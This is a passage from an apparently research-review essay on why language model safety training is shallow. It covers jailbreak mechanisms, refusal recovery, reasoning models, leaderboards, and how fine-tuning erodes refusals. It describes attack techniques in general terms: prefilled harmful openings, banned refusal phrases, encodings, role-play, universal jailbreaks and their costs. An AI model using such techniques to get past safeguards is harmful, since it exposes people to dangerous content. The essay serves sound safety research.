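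The training data may add to the effect. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained models on preference datasets with the answers cut off at various points. They found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones is often in the early tokens.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute the effect to gradient concentration, but they trace it to the structure of language models in general. They argue that early tokens get strong gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency and influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens becomes diluted. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no measurements of it. Pretraining has the same structure,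 so their account seems to imply that it should also teach later tokens poorly, yet pretrained models predict later tokens very well. Lyu and colleagues' explanation avoids this problem because it depends on what the base model has already learned.

Bach and colleagues mainly rely on "base-favoured tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Comparing two Llama 3 models, they counted about 45 such tokens at early positions in harmful contexts and 35 at later ones, against 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting rather than harmful words. The researchers interpret these tokens as places where safety training was incomplete. But any two models whose predictions differ will have some base-favoured tokens, since probabilities must sum to one, and a token can be on the list because safety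 training lowered its probability. The base and aligned models also came from different Llama releases, 3.1 and 3, so safety training may not account for all of the difference.

In a more informative follow-up experiment, as Llama 3.1 8B wrote its reply, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the post-trained model did. Making these reductions proportional to the gap between the two models exaggerated whatever post-training had changed. The share of harmful replies after a short harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general abilities barely changed. So post-training had also shifted predictions beyond the first few tokens in a useful direction, but too weakly to matter.

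### Training models to recover

If models fail to back out of a bad start because they never practise it, the obvious remedy is practice. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text in half of the training cases, and at the start in the rest. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its original answers.

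The extra training made the model much less likely to continue a harmful answer that had been started for it. With 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens they fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, as intended. Prompts that an optimisation program had tuned to defeat the model still worked 18% to 19% of the time, down from 37% on one benchmark and 66% on another. In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

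*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with much longer harmful openings. After 500 tokens of harmful text, a Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. That is a big improvement, but well below what the same kind of training achieves near the start of a reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

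Zhang and colleagues also found that they could bring refusals back by taking the hidden marker that opens the assistant's turn and inserting it partway through a harmful reply. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even 500 tokens in. In open models, a simple classifier that read the activations at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy. Information about harm is therefore available deep into a reply, but safety training has tied it to refusal mainly at the start of a turn. This counts against the idea that the model has learned only a stock phrase.

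Extending safety training deeper into the reply may also be the wrong goal. Lyu and colleagues found that a short stretch of harmful text in the middle of a long refusal could still redirect the reply. They compared three kinds of extra training on Llama 2, and the table shows the share of replies that failed to return to a refusal after 25 tokens of harmful text and after 100.

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
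|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals only | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

Recovery training only partly carries over to new positions. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues repeatedly searched for the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained it to recover from there. With Gemma 2, the resulting model was somewhat worse at recovering from a harmful start than one trained specifically to do that. All the failure rates may be too high, because the test counted any continuation, even harmless rambling, as a failure if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase.

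Other methods affect later positions without relying on the same recovery examples. Bach and colleagues trained models to permanently suppress tokens that the base model favours. Harmful replies after a supplied opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as the standard method. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with the standard method. The depth of the change therefore depends on how developers train the model, and isn't a fixed limit on what later training can change.

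*ShallowDefend* (2026) does nearly the opposite, keeping the intervention early. Its model first writes an assessment of the request, then makes a decision that governs the rest of the reply. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This opening is much harder to disrupt than a stock refusal phrase, but the text after the decision still has little protection of its own.

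### Does reasoning before the answer help?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so they can consider a request before the first word of the answer. This should help if *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) is right that models comply with disguised harmful requests because their refusals involve no deep reasoning.

Reasoning does affect whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models. They generated five lines of reasoning for each prompt and five answers from each line. Answers that shared the same reasoning agreed much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't always determine whether the model refuses.

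They then looked at 32 prompts where the outcome clearly depended on the reasoning. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided whether the model refused or complied. Even when two opening sentences meant almost the same thing, the model could consistently refuse after one and consistently comply after the other, over 15 attempts each. The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason about written safety policies. So the shallow pattern can move from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning, though this seems to depend on the training.

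Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more pessimistic. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only its activations at the first token of reasoning. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier correctly identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time. Regenerating the rest of the response after the first fifth of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome. In 15% to 34% of cases, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

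The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most prompts are clear enough for an early signal to predict the result, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts that could go either way. Even for those, the result was mostly settled within the distilled model's first few sentences. Ri and colleagues also compared the same models with and without reasoning. The usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

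Small changes at the start of the reasoning can have large effects. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the internal refusal signal in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 dropped sharply at the first token they generated. Forcing a single safety-related word into that position cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another. A specially trained token at the start of the reasoning lowered the first model's rate to 2.2%, but with a similar token at the front of the prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documented no safety-specific training for these distilled models, so the signal may be weak because that training was missing. The first token also isn't the only weak point. In other partly aligned models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) locates the sharp drop at the end of the reasoning,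 just before the answer.

Better training might give the reasoning more influence. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a method that starts models with unsafe reasoning and rewards them for overriding it. On most of its measures, this beat training with no supplied reasoning, while supplying safe reasoning made results worse. This is what we would expect from the gradient argument, since a model that always starts with safe reasoning gets no practice at recovering from unsafe reasoning.

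Many existing defences, however, mainly make models more cautious. Ri and colleagues tested nine of them, and one reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with difficult harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. They tested only open models of moderate size, so it is unclear whether the largest reasoning models do better.

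## Do jailbreaks show pretraining competing with safety training?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One way is to write the start of the harmful answer for the model, but users of a commercial chatbot can usually only type messages. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations in *Jailbroken* for why typed messages alone worked so often: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

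Competing objectives arise because companies train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some prompts make these aims conflict, so that refusing would require a reply that the rest of the training made very unlikely. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

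Of the two, competing objectives sounds more like the layering argument, because it suggests that pretraining keeps pushing the model towards a harmful answer and safety training only holds the model back until someone finds the right prompt.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so safety training should have handled them. When they sent the requests unaltered, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. They then tried 28 attacks and labelled the replies by hand. For every request and every model, at least one attack worked.

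To check that they hadn't just tailored the attacks to those 32 requests, they had GPT-4 write a larger set. They kept the 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused, and didn't look at these requests until they had collected the results. Between them, the three strongest attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The best single attack worked on 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, whether or not it was accurate.

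Some attacks included instructions that made a refusal awkward to write, such as requiring a cheerful opening or banning the usual wording of refusals. Others put the request in an unusual form, such as a computer encoding. The strongest attacks combined several techniques of both kinds.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the instructions mattered. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests (22%) when the prompt told it to begin with a compliant phrase, but only 2 (6%) when the prompt told it to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 8 (25%) when the prompt forbade refusal wording, and none when the prompt reversed those rules. These counts are small, but the differences make it unlikely that the attacks worked just by being long or strange.

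### What is competing with what?

No training objective runs when a model answers a user. If objectives compete, they must do so through the probabilities that training left behind.

A simplified version of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how this could happen. Training raises a reward *r*, while a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from a reference model. For a prompt *x*, the ideal solution gives each reply *y* the probability

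$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference model's probabilities are still there, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the reference model would refuse a harmful request 5% of the time, and the reward for refusing is higher by 5β. The trained model then refuses about 89% of the time. If a rewording cuts the reference model's refusals to 0.1% and leaves the rewards alone, the trained model refuses only about 13% of the time.

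Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and we can learn little from the formula about prompts unlike any in training. But the formula supports Wei and colleagues' point that the conflict can come from the training objective itself. They note that the objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, included both a penalty of this kind and a term for predicting pretraining text.

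Their claim can be roughly restated without describing forces inside the model. Some prompts contain both cues that training linked to answering and cues that it linked to refusing. Sometimes the cues for answering have the stronger effect, and developers couldn't fully prevent that without losing some of what the other objectives rewarded. This claim is about trade-offs in training and doesn't require the model to have a suppressed wish to give harmful answers.

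The cues for answering often come from post-training too. When an attack forbids the usual wording of refusals, Wei and colleagues think the model obeys at first mainly because it has learned to follow instructions. Pretraining matters more once the reply has begun, because the base model tends to finish what has been started. A base model has no settled habit of obeying a user, so the obedience this attack exploits is part of the mask in the shoggoth cartoon, and the attack mostly sets one product of post-training against another.

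*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further and places the competition entirely within the preference data. On this account, it occurs where a response counts as both helpful and harmful, and training sometimes leads the model to put helpfulness first. That probably understates the role of pretraining once the model has begun its reply. Still, a successful jailbreak doesn't by itself show that pretraining has overridden safety training.

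### Gaps in coverage

Mismatched generalisation can occur without a competing objective. If nearly all the safety examples are in ordinary prose, a model may learn to refuse harmful requests in prose but learn much less about refusing them in other formats. It would then handle an oddly formatted harmful request much like a harmless one in the same format.

The encoding attack is the clearest example. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but its low rate reflects trouble with the encoding, not greater safety. Wei and colleagues labelled 91% of its replies unclear, and it also failed on a harmless encoded request. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding, but its safety training only partly carried over to encoded requests, of which it refused 66%.

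Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, which applies when safety training included too few examples of a kind of harmful request. This looks more like a milder case of uneven coverage than a separate problem.

It is hard to tell from a successful attack which explanation applies, because the most effective attacks use both. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, for instance, attribute a rise in success from 14.3% to 71.4% to mismatched generalisation, but they got it by combining techniques in a small test of one open model. More targeted observations would help:

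- **Changing the instructions but keeping the format.** If the attack stops working, as it did when Wei and colleagues reversed their rules, the instructions matter and competing objectives is the better explanation. If any instruction in that format works, a gap in coverage is more likely.
- **Adding refusals in the format that the attack uses.** If coverage is the whole problem, this should stop the attack without making the model refuse harmless requests in the same format. If objectives compete, the gain in safety should cost some helpfulness.
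- **Giving instruction-following more or less weight in training, with the safety data held fixed.** Competing objectives predicts that vulnerability will rise and fall with that weight.
- **Asking the model whether the disguised request is harmful.** If it doesn't recognise the harm, that points to a gap in coverage. If it does recognise the harm and answers anyway, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned to act on that knowledge in an unusual format.

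Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play. That could be a real trade-off, or the model could have learned a crude rule against role-play. Wei and colleagues couldn't settle such questions because they had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

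Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) carried out part of the recognition test in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They asked four leading commercial models to classify 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The models labelled the requests harmful in 1,439 of 1,440 cases, counting blocked or refused attempts as harmful. So the models can almost certainly recognise these requests as harmful when they are stated plainly. The result doesn't show that they can recognise the same requests in disguise, which is the case that matters for jailbreaks.

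### Has scale solved the problem?

Wei and colleagues predicted that scaling alone wouldn't fix either weakness. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, whatever the model's size, and a more capable model can process more formats that safety training may not have covered. They argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity.

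The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI also compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

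Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. AISI used requests about biological misuse to compare two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one and over 7 hours for the other. AISI attributes differences like this mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran a larger comparison in June and July 2026. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five areas of misuse.

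| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are a large improvement on 2023, when a few dozen attacks were enough to get an answer to every request. But they don't prove that the models are secure, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, calls the test "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt by repeatedly querying the target, and in February 2026 AISI had announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time.

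Newer models also aren't always harder to jailbreak. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Comparing models from the same company partly controls for effort, and here too capability seems to matter little. The August 2026 edition of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an index from the security company F5, lists security scores of 97.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98.01 for Claude Fable 5, although their average performance scores were far apart, at 23.7% and 59.9%.

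The best evidence that scale does help is in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with 11 known attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. For the three models with 31 billion weights or fewer, the average rise was about 21 percentage points. If the overall average counts each model equally, the five larger ones hardly got worse on average.

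I wouldn't put much weight on a comparison of three models with five, and Maple and colleagues call the finding tentative. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. These models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or they may have misunderstood the altered requests.

The way a company runs a model can matter as much as its size. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which compares 15 commercial models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was turned on. Ri and colleagues' results on smaller open models gave little reason to expect such a big effect. Against Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models in the comparison, 2.2% of single-message attacks succeeded, as did 11.2% of those spread over several messages.

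Overall, Wei and colleagues' narrow prediction has held up well. Robustness has improved a great deal, but mostly where companies have worked on it.

### Training and filters

Much of that work happens outside the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* distinguishes safeguards built into a model, through its pretraining data and post-training, from those a company adds when deploying it, such as monitoring and access controls. A filter can make the product safer by blocking a request before it reaches the model, even if the model would have answered it.

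Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked plain requests before the model generated anything. These rates differ slightly between their two sets of requests. The table lists them beside the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Area | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
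| Biological | 81–83% | none found | 97–100% | none found |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 0–3% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model, and biology is also where both companies blocked most plain requests. This suggests that filters account for much of the resistance there. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies may also have done more safety training on biology, and the blocking rates don't show what stopped the disguised requests. In chemistry, Grok's system blocked 39% of plain requests, and the model was still easy to break.

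The same figures make Claude Fable 5's perfect result hard to interpret. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request in all five areas, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the model would have done by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are more informative because OpenAI's system blocked at most 20% of chemical, nuclear and explosives requests in advance. In those areas, the model still didn't comply with any of the plain requests, and no universal jailbreak turned up. Its own training may have become much more robust, though filters that act later, on the model's reasoning or its reply, could also explain the result.

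Wei and colleagues suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might mean no longer pretraining a model first and fine-tuning it afterwards. Filters don't refute this, since a well-defended product can still contain a model with the weaknesses Wei and colleagues described. GPT-5.6 Sol is a hint that the usual training sequence can do better than they feared, but only tests of the model without its filters would show how much better.

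Safety-capability parity matters most for filters. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can decode text that a weaker monitoring model can't. But a monitor can match the model's abilities without being a second model of the same size. Timm and colleagues recommend monitors that read the main model's internal activations, as Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' simple classifier did. These monitors can use whatever the main model has understood.

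## Why does further training weaken safety behaviour so easily?

Filters protect a model only while its developer runs it. Once a company releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, other people can train it further, and this often weakens its refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on as few as 10 examples compromised a model's safety. Training on ordinary, harmless data can have the same effect.

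Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured this in two open models. They gave some copies extra safety training, then fine-tuned every copy on harmless, general-purpose instructions. The table shows how often each copy gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which allows only low-rank changes to the weights, did much less damage at first.

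| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights trained | 100 harmless examples, LoRA | 5,000 harmless examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
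| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Other abilities declined less than safety did, but sometimes more than Guo and colleagues suggest. On a four-option test of general knowledge, the Llama copy with 256 safety examples fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after full training on 100 examples. The matching Qwen copy fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can extend to safety.

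The number of fine-tuning examples doesn't reliably predict how much safety declines. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on 3,000 random examples from another harmless dataset, and unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama. Guo and colleagues used only 100 examples from that dataset and got unsafe answer rates of 73.6% for Qwen and 66.9% for Llama. The two teams used different test requests and training settings, so the figures reflect those choices as much as the models themselves. Still, both teams found that safety declined, and several groups have tried to explain why.

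### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are pulled back towards their pretraining distribution, an effect it calls elasticity. It divides this effect into two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the tendency of more heavily fine-tuned models to return to that distribution faster when trained in the opposite direction.

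Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store. This is the token's training loss in different units, so a model that predicts better needs fewer bits. They define the compression rate as the encoded length divided by the original length, so a lower rate means better compression.

They then consider a model trained on a large dataset *D*₁, such as the pretraining text, and a small one *D*₂, such as the safety data. A still smaller third dataset disturbs the model. Their theorem is that the compression rate γ of each original dataset shifts in inverse proportion to its size:

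$$\frac{\Delta\gamma_2}{\Delta\gamma_1} \propto \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches further. In Tice and colleagues' pipeline, the base model trained on 550 billion tokens and fine-tuning used about 4 billion, a ratio of about 138. By that ratio, a disturbance that changed the compression of the base model's data by 0.001 bits per token would change the compression of the fine-tuning data by about 0.14 bits per token. But the theorem gives the ratio only up to a constant, which in the proof divides it by the square of a parameter that Ji and colleagues assume to be large, so the real difference could be much smaller.

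The proof also assumes that the probabilities of texts in all the datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their theory. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train in sequence, and the pretraining text is usually absent by the time someone fine-tunes the finished model. Pretraining can then affect the outcome only through the weights it produced, and the theorem doesn't describe those weights. Ji and colleagues also interpret a rise in the theorem's normalised rate as damage, but this rate is a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression.

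The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on the experiments. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). The result is consistent, but the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable ones.

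To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the initial training started out better, declined faster and ended up worse. The early decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models, among versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and in TinyLlama checkpoints that had seen more pretraining text. When they reversed the order for film reviews, training on negative ones first, they found the same kind of rebound. So elasticity, if it exists, isn't specifically a pull towards bad behaviour.

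Gradient size could explain a fast initial decline without any pull from pretraining. Improbable tokens produce the largest gradients, so a model that has thoroughly learned to avoid harmful answers gets a bigger correction from each harmful example. This wouldn't explain the more interesting result, that the most heavily trained models ended up worse than the others. But the new data pushed the models in the same direction as a pull from pretraining would, so these tests can't cleanly separate the two effects.

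### The geometric account

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain the damage without giving the pretraining data any special role. They start from an approximation for the safety lost after a small change Δθ to the weights:

$$\text{loss of safety} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} F\, \Delta\theta$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's safe answers change when its weights move in each direction. If only a few directions matter, harmless training should be almost perfectly safe. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would put about a millionth of its squared length into those directions.

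Springer and colleagues argue that the update starts out clear of the sensitive directions but doesn't stay clear. If *g* is the initial gradient of the new task and *t* is training time, the weights move by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term describes a straight line. The second describes how the path bends as the gradient changes during training, and it can point into the sensitive directions even when *g* doesn't. Movement in those directions then grows with the square of training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A model could therefore seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

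They call the requirements for this the alignment instability condition:

- Safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions.
- The new task's first updates almost entirely avoid those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path into them.

The proof shows that damage follows if all three requirements hold, but it applies only to the early part of training. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, which is too strong, because they didn't measure the third requirement. Measuring it for a large model takes too much computation.

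They did find that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity of safe answers. They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. When all its weights were trained, Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after mathematics problems, 3.65 after bad medical advice and 4.51 after openly harmful data. Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 after the same mathematics problems, close to the 3.98 it reached after harmful data. When Llama was trained on the mathematics problems with LoRA, its score barely changed, at 1.10, so harmless training doesn't always erode safety.

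In the fully fine-tuned models, weight changes from the more damaging datasets generally overlapped more with the sensitive directions, with one dataset as an exception. With LoRA there was no clear relationship. Springer and colleagues calculated the overlap from the finished weight changes, so it shows that damaging runs ended up in sensitive directions, but not that they started outside those directions and curved into them, which is the new part of the theory.

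### Narrow refusals

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, work with the model's probabilities instead of directions in its weights. They split the effect of a fine-tuning step on the chance of a safe answer into two parts. A driving force comes from the new data, and a rebound force comes from the model's existing predictions. In the simplest case, where answers are one token long and training on one doesn't carry over to others, the rebound force is

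$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -P_{\text{safe}}\sum_i a_i^2 + P_{\text{unsafe}}\sum_j b_j^2$$

Each *a* is one safe answer's share of all safe answers, and each *b* is the same for unsafe ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings. The force is −0.89 if it always refuses with the same phrase, but only −0.08 if its refusals are spread evenly over ten phrases. This is because each training step lowers every answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score of a single dominant phrase falls the most. This fits well with shallow alignment, where refusals nearly always begin with one or two stock phrases.

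Huang and colleagues tested whether the variety of refusals in safety training affects how long safety behaviour lasts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of refusals. The first repeated a single sentence, the second used ten sentences, the third had varied answers written by another model, and the fourth had those answers rewritten in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety behaviour faster, whether the next training data was harmful or consisted of ordinary instructions. This is a reason to use more varied safety data.

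Huang and colleagues present these results as consistent with their theory. The results don't measure the forces directly, and calculating those forces in a large model is impractical. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, so it may not hold for a company's full post-training.

### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues argue that the damage occurs near the model's output. In their view, a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and safety training connects that recognition to a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the connection but leaves the recognition largely intact.

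Researchers measured how strongly the model's predictions reacted to changes in the most sensitive direction of each weight matrix. In one matrix of the final network layer, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples multiplied this sensitivity by 11.2 for refusals but only by 1.2 for science questions. They also decoded the activations after each layer into likely next words. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher.

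Some of Guo and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But those activations feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, so copying them would restore nearly any behaviour, wherever the damage had occurred. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama copy, which they took as a sign that safety knowledge had survived. But Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from a base model with no safety training.

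A more useful experiment, by Guo and colleagues, tested the common explanation that harmless datasets weaken safety because they contain a few examples that push directly against it. They ranked examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety, and trained Llama on the 100 with the least conflict. Unsafe answers still reached 53% to 55% with one ranking method and 62% to 71% with another, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. So conflict can make the damage worse, but isn't necessary for it. This roughly fits the theory of Springer and colleagues, in which an update that initially avoids the sensitive directions can still end up in them.

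### Is the model really returning to pretraining?

These accounts overlap considerably, and a model that loses its refusals will often behave more like its base model whatever the cause. But elasticity attributes the fragility to the size of pretraining, so it predicts a return specifically to the pretraining distribution. The other accounts imply that any recently learned behaviour would be fragile if it depended on a few sensitive directions or a narrow set of phrases. Only elasticity gives the layering argument much support, because it implies that earlier dispositions tend to return. The evidence so far favours the other, more general accounts, though not decisively.

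Huang and colleagues trained models to give harmful advice, and most of this behaviour disappeared after a few steps of training on good advice. Elasticity also predicts this reversal, because the original models hadn't given such harmful advice, so the result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

Bach and colleagues have the most direct evidence that models move towards their pretrained versions. They compared training on harmless examples that produced large gradients with training on examples that produced medium ones. After training on the large-gradient examples, Qwen's divergence was 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its aligned version. With medium-gradient examples, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. The large-gradient examples were more damaging and brought Qwen closer to its pretrained version, but they were largely tasks with short answers, unlike an assistant's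 usual long ones, so some of the movement may have been in style. Even after training on the large-gradient examples, Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

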